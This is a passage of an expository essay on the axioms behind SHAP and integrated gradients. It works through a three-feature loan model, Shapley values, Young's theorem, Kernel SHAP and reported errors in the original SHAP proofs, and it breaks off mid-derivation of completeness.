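# The axioms behind SHAP and integrated gradients, and why these methods score given features rather than learn new ones

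## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides a machine-learning model's output on one input among the parts of that input. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 75, an attribution lists how many points came from her income, how many came from her time in her job, and how many her debts took away. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report dozens of methods for computing such lists. Two methods from 2017 stand out because their inventors defended them with axioms, meaning properties that any acceptable attribution ought to have. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Each team argued that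 its axioms single out its own method.

### A loan model with three features

A trained model is a function F that takes n numbers and returns one. (Where a model returns several, such as a probability for each possible label, an attribution deals with one of them at a time.) Training sets the constants inside F from past examples. Real models can have billions of constants, but one line of arithmetic is enough to show how attribution works:

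F = 20 + 0.5 × income + 2 × years + 0.1 × income × years − debt

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and "years" is the number of years an applicant has spent in her present job. An applicant with an income of 60, five years in the job and a debt of 15 scores 20 + 30 + 10 + 30 − 15 = 75.

Income, years and debt are the **features**, the units that receive scores. Someone chooses them before the attribution method runs. They are usually the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also allows a feature to be a group, such as a patch of neighbouring pixels or a stretch of a time series. Grouping matters because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel is a feature.

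A score of 75 means little without something to compare it with. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The **baseline** is the reference input that represents this absence. They use an all-black image for image models and, for text models, replace the numbers that encode each word with zeros. For the loan model, the baseline is a typical applicant with an income of 40, two years in the job and a debt of 10. Her score is 42, which leaves 33 points to explain.

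An **attribution** is a list of three numbers that add up to 33. One such list is income 17, years 21 and debt −5, where the minus sign means that the applicant's debt lowered her score relative to the baseline. These numbers depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were an applicant with no income, no time in a job and no debt, its score would be 20, the gap would be 55, and the same way of dividing it would give income 45, years 25 and debt −15. Income would now outrank years, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

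### Coalitions and the value function

To find out what each feature contributes, SHAP looks at what happens when only some of them are present. A **coalition** is a subset of the features that the method treats as present while it treats the rest as absent. The **value function** v(S) is the rule that fixes the model's output when only the features in S are present. The simplest rule feeds the model the applicant's values for the present features and the baseline's values for the absent ones:

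| Features present | Income, years, debt | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40, 2, 10 | 42 |
| income | 60, 2, 10 | 56 |
| years | 40, 5, 10 | 60 |
| debt | 40, 2, 15 | 37 |
| income and years | 60, 5, 10 | 80 |
| income and debt | 60, 2, 15 | 51 |
| years and debt | 40, 5, 15 | 55 |
| all three | 60, 5, 15 | 75 |

Income alone adds 14 points to the baseline and years alone adds 18, but together they add 38, six more than the sum of the two. The extra six points are an **interaction**, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. They come from the product term in F, which makes each extra thousand dollars of income add more points for someone who has been in her job longer.

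SHAP averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could join. Here that splits the six points evenly between income and years, giving them 17 and 21. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers for this model, but the two methods don't always agree. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the two underlying rules coincide only when the function is a sum of products, with no variable repeated inside a product, plus separate functions of single variables. An even split is also not the only one that adds up to 33. Giving all six points to income (income 20, years 18, debt −5) or to years (income 14, years 24, debt −5) produces the same total. Choosing among these lists takes some further principle, which the axioms are meant to provide.

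Sarpong and Commey distinguish three value functions, each with a different rule for absent features. The single-reference rule is the one in the table. The marginal rule draws the absent values from many reference inputs and averages the resulting outputs. The conditional rule averages only over inputs that share the values of the present features. Suppose past applicants averaged two years in their jobs, but those with an income of 60 averaged four, and the average debt was 10 in both groups. With only income present, the single-reference and marginal rules both give 56, while the conditional rule gives 72, because a high income is then also evidence of a longer time in the job. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional rule but suggest treating the features as independent to simplify the computation, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal one.

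### Slopes

Integrated gradients uses slopes instead of coalitions. The **gradient** of F is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is how fast the output changes, per unit of that feature, when the feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients and are the same for every input. Practitioners often debug linear models by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues start from this practice and treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficients for a deep network.

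In a non-linear model, however, the slopes change from point to point. An extra thousand dollars of income adds 1 point at the applicant's values but 0.7 at the baseline. Multiplying the applicant's slopes by the differences between her values and the baseline gives 20 for income, 24 for years and −5 for debt. These add up to 39, which is six too many because the interaction between income and years is counted in full for both. Using the slopes at the baseline instead gives a total of 27, which is six too few.

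The mismatch can be much larger. Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by its slope at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These total 130.5, so a firm that used them to set its departments' bonuses would hold the departments responsible for about 50% more than the actual increase. Integrated gradients corrects the total by averaging the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input.

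Neither repair gives the interaction its own entry. The scores for income and years include the six points, and someone who has only the list 17, 21, −5 can't recover them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

### One prediction or the whole model

SHAP and integrated gradients both explain a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee call such methods local, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) contrasts them with methods that explain how a model works over an entire data set. A feature can matter to the model overall and still get a score of zero for one prediction. In the loan model, every extra thousand dollars of debt lowers the output by a point, but an applicant who owes exactly 10, the baseline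 amount, gets a debt score of zero. That zero correctly shows that her debt doesn't differ from the baseline, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores debt.

Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from interpretability and causal effects, which people often confuse with it. They define interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A causal effect is the change that would result from intervening on a feature in the world. If the applicant sells her car to pay off her debt and then loses her job because she can't get to work, her score will not rise by the amount the attribution assigned to debt. They write that most attribution methods measure causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

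### Why researchers turned to axioms

Before 2017, researchers mostly tried to choose between attributions by testing them. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss two such tests for image models. In one, the tester randomly changes the brightness of the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output drops. If the attribution is good, the drop should be large. But the output may drop only because the altered images look like nothing in the training data. A loan model would face the same problem with an applicant who had forty years in her job and no income. In the other test, people draw boxes around the objects in a set of images, and the tester measures how much of the attribution falls inside the boxes. This assumes that the model should rely only on the object, but sometimes the surroundings matter too, and in one of their pictures, of a cabbage butterfly, part of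 the attribution falls on the leaf.

An odd-looking attribution has several possible causes. The attribution method may be flawed, the model may really rely on something odd, or the test may have fed the model unnatural inputs. In the second case the attribution is accurate, and a developer would want to see it. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that would distinguish these causes, so they turned to axioms. Whether a method satisfies an axiom is a matter of proof, so it does not depend on any data set or on how well a particular model behaves. In their view, this rules out artifacts of the attribution method, though not those of the data or the network.

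That last claim seems a bit strong. Proving that a method has certain properties rules out the faults those properties describe, but it doesn't show that these are all the faults that matter. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, agree that the difficulty of testing drove researchers to axioms, but they find the axioms often too restrictive.

Lundberg and Lee turned to axioms for a different reason. They noticed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature, and they wanted to know when to prefer one method over another. They also tested SHAP with user studies that compared its scores with human intuition.

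### Where the axioms come from

Both methods draw on earlier work for their axioms. SHAP's come from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how players might divide what they gain by working together. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), derives a unique division from three axioms. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates it with a market for gloves, in which a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. If one person owns a left glove and another owns a right glove, each gets 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove joins them, the left glove's owner gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. SHAP uses the same division, with features as the players and the model's output as the dollar.

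The axioms of integrated gradients come from a related problem, how to split the cost of a shared project. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended Shapley's value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Ten years later Billera, Heath and Raanan, in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, used the result to set charges for a service that an institution buys in bulk and many small users pay for. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) identify the institution as Cornell University. Economists then restated the theory as axioms about costs alone, and integrated gradients applies the same rule to a model instead of a cost function.

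In economics, where these axioms originated, they are partly principles of fairness, and such principles can conflict. The dummy axiom gives a feature a score of zero if the function does not depend on it. Moulin and Vohra (2003) explain in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* that, for economists, this axiom expresses the idea that nobody should pay for costs they did not cause. They contrast it with the principle that equal demands should carry equal charges, which is why a letter to a remote farm costs the same as one across town. The two principles are incompatible, and societies use both. There seems to be much less room for choice with a model, because a positive score for a column that F does not use would be a mistake. So the dummy axiom still applies to models, but for a different reason, and each of the other axioms needs its own new justification. The theorems don't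 carry over automatically either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that critics found gaps in the original uniqueness argument for integrated gradients, some of them due to differences between models and cost functions.

### Scoring features and learning them

Everything so far starts from an existing list of features. An attribution method takes n inputs and returns one number for each. Its axioms govern how credit is divided among those inputs, so they cannot add new features to the list. Representation learning instead returns new variables, computed from the inputs or from a network's activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network), and training determines their definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues made this distinction, contrasting their focus on "base level input features" with research into what individual neurons compute.

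The loan model uses a new variable of this kind, income times years, which is roughly what the applicant has earned in her present job. It is 300 thousand dollars for her and 80 thousand for the baseline. The score depends on this product, but the table has no column for it. If earnings in the job become a fourth variable, the 33 points divide into 10 for income, 6 for years, 22 for earnings in the job and −5 for debt. The largest entry is now for a variable that is missing from the original list of three. Here anyone can see the product in the formula. In a large network, someone would have to find it, show that the network uses it and work out what to call it, whereas the applicant already knows what her income is.

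Researchers disagree about how much the axioms can settle. Some think the axioms determine the right explanation, because only one set of scores meets a few modest requirements on how to divide a prediction. Critics reply that scores can satisfy every axiom and still tell people little of what they wanted to know about the model. Others think the problem starts with the list of features itself, and that explaining a model requires first learning the variables in which it works.

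## The case for SHAP's axioms

Lundberg and Lee start from the idea that an explanation is itself a model. A simple model is its own best explanation, they write, and anyone who can read the loan formula can see what it does. Nobody can read a deep network that way, so people explain it with a simpler model that behaves like the network near the input they care about. Lundberg and Lee call this simpler model the explanation model. They argue that if it is a plain sum and meets a few modest requirements, only one choice of scores is possible.

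### An explanation as a sum

The explanation model has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's score, and φ₀ is a constant. For the loan applicant, SHAP gives g = 42 + 17 (if income is present) + 21 (if years is present) − 5 (if debt is present). With all three present the sum is 75, as it should be. With income alone it is 59, while the loan model's output for that coalition is 56. The sum is exact for four of the eight coalitions and three points too high for the other four, which contain either income or years but not both. No sum of this form could match all eight, because income and years interact.

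A function h_x links the two models by turning z′, a list of ones and zeros, into an input for the original model f. The value function from the loan table is then v(S) = f(h_x(z′)), where S is the set of features marked 1 in z′.

The six earlier methods that Lundberg and Lee brought under this form compute their scores in different ways. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. For images, it makes these copies by replacing patches of pixels with the average of their neighbours. DeepLIFT compares the network's output with its output on a reference input and passes the difference back, layer by layer, to the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to DeepLIFT with a reference of zero for every neuron. The remaining three methods already used Shapley's formula. Shapley regression values require training a new model for every subset of the features.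 Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence avoid this retraining by averaging over data and sampling the subsets.

So the uniqueness claim covers only explanations of this form. A decision rule or a list with separate entries for interactions lies outside it.

### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Local accuracy is the requirement that the explanation model be right about the input it explains:

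f(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ x′ᵢ

The list of ones and zeros for the actual input is x′, which is all ones for the loan applicant. This requirement rules out multiplying slopes by differences, which overshot the applicant's total by six points. The constant φ₀ must also equal v(∅), the output with every feature absent. That condition appears in the version in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Without it, an explanation that set φ₀ to 75 and gave every feature a zero would satisfy all three properties.

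Missingness requires that φᵢ = 0 whenever x′ᵢ = 0. It applies to features that are already absent from the input before the method removes any. A text model may have a column for every word in its vocabulary, and missingness prevents a method from giving a nonzero score to a word that the text doesn't contain. (A developer who thinks that the lack of a "thank you" lowered a review's rating has to treat a count of zero as an ordinary value.) All six earlier methods satisfy missingness. It doesn't constrain the loan applicant's scores, since all her features are present. It is mostly a technical condition that makes theorems about games apply to this class of explanations.

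Consistency does most of the work. Take two models, f and f′, with value functions v and v′. If

v′(S) − v′(S without i) ≥ v(S) − v(S without i)

for every coalition S, then feature i's score for f′ must be at least its score for f. In words, if a change to the model makes a feature add at least as much to every coalition, the feature's score can't fall. Game theorists call the same property strong monotonicity. One of its attractions for them, according to *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023), is that it deters players from deliberately underperforming. A column in a table can't slack off, so consistency needs a different defence when the players are features.

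### A score that falls as the effect rises

That defence comes from decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests ending in a number, and many widely used models add up hundreds of such trees. The example first appeared in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, developed it further. Two small trees score a patient's risk of a disease from two symptoms:

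| Symptoms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| fever only | 0 | 0 |
| cough only | 0 | 10 |
| both | 80 | 90 |

Model B adds ten points to Model A's output if the patient has a cough. If a quarter of the patients fall in each row, the average output is 20 for A and 25 for B. The patient in question has both symptoms.

The Saabas method, an older way to explain a single prediction from a tree, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the symptom just tested. Model A tests for fever first. The average rises from 20 to 40 once fever is known and to 80 once cough is known, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Model B tests for cough first, because cough matters more in that model. The average rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough therefore gets a lower score in the model that relies on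 it more.

Gain and split count, two common measures of a feature's importance over a whole data set, have the same flaw. Gain is the reduction in mean squared error from the tests on a feature, and split count is the number of tests that use it.

| Measure | Cough, A | Cough, B | Fever, A | Fever, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
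| SHAP | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

Cough's SHAP score rises by five points. This is right, because knowing about the cough moves the average by 25 instead of 20 when the fever is unknown, and by 45 instead of 40 when it is known. Fever adds the same amounts in both models, so its score stays at 30.

Consistency seems desirable even without any theory, because a developer who retrains a model and sees a feature's score fall would naturally conclude that the model now relies on that feature less. With the Saabas method or gain, the score can fall when the model actually relies on the feature more. However, SHAP isn't always the only consistent choice. For importance over a whole data set, Lundberg and colleagues found that an older measure, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much the error grows, is also consistent.

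### The Shapley formula

The scores that SHAP assigns are

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (M − |S|)! / M!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and M is the number of features present in the input. The weight is the share of joining orders in which i completes S. The other |S| − 1 features can come before i in (|S| − 1)! orders and the remaining ones can follow in (M − |S|)! orders, out of M! in all.

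Equation 8 of Lundberg and Lee's paper has |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! in the numerator instead. Those weights are correct when S is the coalition before feature i joins, but the bracket in equation 8 treats S as the coalition after i has joined. When all M features are present, the printed weight for the full coalition contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg gives an example where the printed formula can be computed but gives the wrong values. Only two of three units are present in the input, and the output is 0 with neither of them, 1 with either and 2 with both. Equation 8 gives each of the two units half a point, which leaves one of the two points unexplained. The correct formula, with M = 2, gives them one point each. The error is only in the printed formula, and the 2018 paper on trees prints it correctly.

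A three-feature game shows the formula at work. The output is 8 if features 1 and 3 are both present. Otherwise it is 2 if feature 2 is present, and otherwise it is 0. There are six orders in which the features can join:

| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
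| 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 10/3 | 4/3 | 10/3 |

The formula gives the same results. Feature 1 changes the output in only two coalitions. It adds 8 in {1, 3}, which has weight 1/6, and 6 in {1, 2, 3}, which has weight 1/3, so its score is 8/6 + 6/3 = 10/3. Feature 2 gets 4/3 even though removing it from the actual input would leave the output at 8, because its score comes from coalitions where at least one other feature is missing.

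Lundberg and colleagues later scored interactions separately, replacing the list of feature scores with a table of scores for pairs of features. For the loan applicant, the six points from the interaction between income and years are split equally between the two cells for that pair. The separate effects are then 14 for income, 18 for years and −5 for debt. The uniqueness theorem does not cover explanations of this kind, but the pair scores follow from similar axioms.

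### Young's theorem

To show that SHAP values are unique, Lundberg and Lee rely on a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young published in 1985. Young had already given a short proof in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982). Shapley's own derivation used linearity and the dummy axiom, but Young showed that strong monotonicity alone can replace both. The Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. This helps the case for SHAP, because it is hard to say why the explanation of a sum of two models should be the sum of their explanations. Most people would more easily accept that a feature's score shouldn't fall when its effect grows.

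The key step is to apply monotonicity in both directions. If a player adds the same amounts in two games, its score in each must be at least its score in the other, so the two scores are equal. Game theorists call this requirement of equal scores marginality. It is weaker than monotonicity, but *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* notes that it is enough for Young's theorem.

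The proof for the three-feature game takes only a few lines, using a device from Pintér's *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008). Feature 2 adds 2 when it joins first, 2 when it joins one other feature and 0 when it joins both. In a second game, all three features behave like that, so any one of them produces 2, any two produce 4, and all three produce 4. The features are interchangeable in this second game, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores add up to 4, which gives each feature 4/3. Feature 2 adds the same amounts in both games, so it must also get 4/3 in the original game. That leaves 8 − 4/3 = 20/3 for features 1 and 3, which are interchangeable in the original game and so get 10/3 each. The axioms therefore determine all three scores without any averaging over orders.

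Young's proof for any number of players breaks a game into blocks. Each block yields a fixed amount if every member of some group is present, and nothing otherwise. The three-feature game consists of 2 for feature 2, 8 for features 1 and 3 together, and −2 for all three together. The proof proceeds by induction on the number of blocks. (Young first sets aside a part of the game that treats all players alike, but the idea is the same without this.)

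Suppose the axioms already fix the scores in every game with fewer blocks. If a player is outside at least one of the groups, deleting that group's block does not change what the player adds to any coalition. By marginality, the player's score is then the same as in the smaller game, where the axioms already fix it. The remaining players belong to every group. They are interchangeable, so they split the rest of the total equally. Since the Shapley value satisfies the axioms, these scores must be the Shapley values.

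Both proofs compare the model being explained with other models, including some that nobody would train. Van Batenburg explicitly constructs, for any game, a model that outputs the game's values on the few inputs that h_x can produce and zero on all others. Someone might object that a method should only have to behave well on realistic models. Pintér partly answers this objection by proving that Young's axioms still single out the Shapley value within several narrower classes of games, such as those in which adding a player never lowers the total. This result does not settle whether the models people train form such a class.

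### Why symmetry has to be an axiom

Lundberg and Lee's theorem omits the symmetry axiom in Young's theorem. They claimed in their supplementary material that consistency implies symmetry, but Van Batenburg shows that this is false.

Local accuracy, missingness and consistency don't single out the Shapley values, as one order from the table of joining orders shows. If we always add the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and credit each with what it adds, the scores in the three-feature game are 0, 2 and 6. They add up to 8, so local accuracy holds. Missingness holds because no feature is absent from the input, and an absent feature could be given zero. Each score is what one feature adds to one particular coalition, so it can't fall when that feature adds more to every coalition, and consistency holds too. But these are not the Shapley values, and features 1 and 3 get 0 and 6 even though swapping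 them would leave the game unchanged.

Van Batenburg's example has two features. The output is 3 with both present, 1 with only one and 0 with neither. A method that adds the features in a fixed order scores them 2 and 1, while the Shapley value is 1.5 for each. He traces the error to where Lundberg and Lee swap the two features and expect their scores to swap too, which already assumes symmetry. The example comes from a bachelor's thesis, which carries less authority than a paper that thousands have cited, but anyone can check it by hand.

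Without symmetry, infinitely many methods satisfy the other three properties, because any weighted average of fixed-order methods does. For the loan applicant, these methods can divide the six interaction points between income and years in any proportion, whereas symmetry requires an even split.

Symmetry also matters for the argument from trees. The Saabas method fails consistency because the order in which it takes features changes with the tree. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the failure to its use of a single order, but a single order that stayed the same would satisfy consistency. Suppose that a method always takes cough first and fever second. Cough's score then rises from 20 in Model A to 25 in Model B, as consistency requires. Fever gets 40 in both, so it still outranks cough in Model B, where cough has the larger effect. Consistency alone makes it safe to compare one feature's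 scores across two models, but comparing two features within one model, which is what most users do with these lists, also requires symmetry.

Restoring symmetry for all units, including those absent from the input, would conflict with the other properties. Suppose that unit 1 is present, unit 2 is absent, and both play the same part in the model. Missingness requires a score of zero for unit 2, and symmetry then requires the same for unit 1, which leaves nothing to account for the output. Van Batenburg therefore limits symmetry and consistency to the units present in the input, and then proves that local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency leave exactly one explanation for a given h_x.

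The repair seems easy to accept, since few people would want two interchangeable features to get different scores. Anyone who accepts the additive form and the rule for absent features but rejects SHAP's scores has to say which of four modest properties they would give up.

### Models with several outputs

Many models have several outputs, and practitioners usually compute SHAP values separately for each. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, asked whether this is only a convenience. Their data set has 15,931 samples with 75 blood and clinical measurements, which a single network uses to predict a person's age, sex and metabolic risk score. Since these outputs are related, a joint attribution could give a measurement some credit for metabolic risk because of its effect on the predicted age.

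They proved that no such method can satisfy Shapley's classical axioms when the axioms apply directly to the whole list of outputs. The blocks from Young's proof show why. Because of additivity, we only need to consider one block that affects one output, say age. The dummy axiom gives features outside the block's group zero for every output. Symmetry gives features inside the group identical lists of scores, and efficiency requires those lists to add up to the block's amount for age and to zero for sex and metabolic risk. So each feature in the group gets an equal share for age and nothing for the other outputs.

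This proof uses additivity where Lundberg and Lee use consistency. Young's argument seems to give the same result if marginality applies to the whole list of outputs, because no step depends on whether the players are dividing one number or several. Biccari and colleagues note that joint explanations remain possible if an axiom is relaxed, for instance by requiring only that a weighted total of the outputs add up.

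They also proved that if two models use the same background data and their outputs never differ by more than some amount, then no SHAP score differs by more than twice that amount. Networks that make nearly the same predictions therefore have nearly the same exact SHAP scores, whatever their internal structure. This is relevant to choosing between one joint network and several separate ones.

### Kernel SHAP

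The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Fifteen features make 32,768 coalitions and thirty make more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's practical contribution was Kernel SHAP, which estimates the scores by weighted regression.

The idea comes from LIME, which chooses the explanation model g by minimising its squared errors over altered inputs, with more weight on some of those inputs than on others and usually a penalty for complexity. LIME's inventors chose the weights by rule of thumb, and the resulting scores can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee dropped the penalty and looked for weights that make the regression return the Shapley values. For a coalition of s features out of M, the weight is

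(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five gets about 0.0014, seventy times less. The empty and the full coalition get infinite weight, which in practice means that g must match the model exactly on both.

For the loan applicant, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, so the regression is ordinary least squares with the three scores constrained to add up to 33. The scores 17, 21 and −5 are off by three points on each of four coalitions, for a total squared error of 36. If all six interaction points go to income, or all to years, the scores are off by six points on each of two coalitions, and the total is 72. The Shapley values are the additive scores that come closest to the model over all coalitions, given these weights. Economists already had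 an equivalent result for games. Van Batenburg found Lundberg and Lee's proof for models incomplete and supplied a full one.

In practice, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee compared it with LIME and with direct sampling of the Shapley formula on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of a hundred, repeating each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer runs of the model than direct sampling did, while LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues gave a fast, exact algorithm that explains a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

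Kernel SHAP owes part of its speed to the marginal rule for absent features.

### The user studies

In their user studies, Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation of a model should match explanations from people who understand it. They therefore used models simple enough to describe in a short story and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

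Lundberg and Lee report two studies in which people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. In the first, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. They then divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1. In the second, 52 people read about three men who together earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men got five, four and no questions right, so they earned five dollars. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars.

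The 2018 paper added a study of Model A from the tree example. Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree to 34 people, again from Mechanical Turk, and told them a patient's risk had gone from 20 to 80 because of a cough and a fever. The participants could divide the 60 points however they liked. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, the symptom the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

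These results are encouraging, but the samples are small, and the published chart for the two 2017 studies shows only the most common answer, not how many people gave it. In two of the three studies the symptoms play identical roles, so an equal split is the obvious answer and the studies mostly show that people like symmetry. The story about the three men is a better test because equal shares would be wrong there, but it is about dividing money fairly, which may not be how people think about a model's prediction. None of the studies showed anyone the same feature in two different models, so they provide no direct evidence that people's judgements are consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense.

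## The case for the axioms of integrated gradients

The case for integrated gradients starts from two mistakes that earlier methods make on very small networks. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote an axiom to rule out each mistake and built a method that satisfies both axioms. They then argued that adding a few more axioms makes this method the only reasonable choice. The method has the properties they claimed, with small corrections, but their argument that it is the only choice needed larger ones.

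### A change that gets no score

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises by 1, and x must account for the rise because it is the only feature. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so multiplying the slope by the change in x gives x a score of zero. The same problem would arise with a loan model if the lender stopped awarding points for income above 50. The applicant's income of 60 would earn more points than the baseline's 40, but the slope at 60 would be zero.

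**Sensitivity(a)** requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Sundararajan and colleagues report that because gradients lack this property, they highlight irrelevant parts of images, as in a picture of a fireboat. LIME can also violate the axiom if the output doesn't change near the input.

### Two networks that compute one function

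DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the flat regions by taking one large step from a reference input to the actual input. This introduces a different problem, which shows up in two networks with two features each:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The only difference is that f subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and g subtracts it before. This matters only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output zero, so f and g agree on every input. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

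DeepLIFT's usual rule scales the contributions to a ReLU so that they add up to the change in its output. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, with 3 coming from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The output rises half as much, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU reduces x₁'s contribution to 2. The sum inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the output rises by the same amount, so the scores are 2 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation also scores the two networks differently.

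**Implementation invariance** requires the same scores for any two networks that have the same output on every input. A large network can often represent one function with several different sets of constants, and which set it ends up with can depend on the random numbers that start its training. If a lender trained its model twice and got the same function both times, it would be odd to give the applicant two different accounts of her score. However, scores that satisfy this axiom can't reveal anything about how a network arrives at its output.

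Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which lets us multiply the slopes of successive steps to get the slope of the whole. They write that the rule does not hold in general for ratios of finite changes. Such ratios do multiply correctly in a chain of steps with one input each, because the intermediate terms cancel. The problem arises when a neuron has several inputs, like the outer ReLU here, because we can divide a finite change among them in more than one way.

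Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two other methods for image networks, also break Sensitivity(a) on the network f. Both send a signal backwards from the output and discard it at any ReLU where it is negative. If x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output steadily from 2 to 0, but both methods always give x₂ a score of zero.

### The formula

Integrated gradients gives feature i the score

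IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the straight line from x′ to x already covered. The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, so the score is the feature's change times its average slope.

In the network with one feature, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the change is 2, and the score is 1, which accounts for the whole rise. For f and g, the output is zero along the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). In the second half, the slopes are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The averages over the whole line are 0.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by the changes of 3 and 1 gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The scores are the same for both networks because a function's slopes don't depend on how a network computes it. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's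 scores approach these as its steps get smaller.

For the loan applicant, the slope for income is 0.5 + 0.1 × years. Years averages 3.5 along the line, so the average slope for income is 0.85 and its score is 20 × 0.85 = 17. The slope for years averages 7, so its score is 3 × 7 = 21.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up a function's rate of change gives its total change. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output after a fraction α of the line. Each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

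h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

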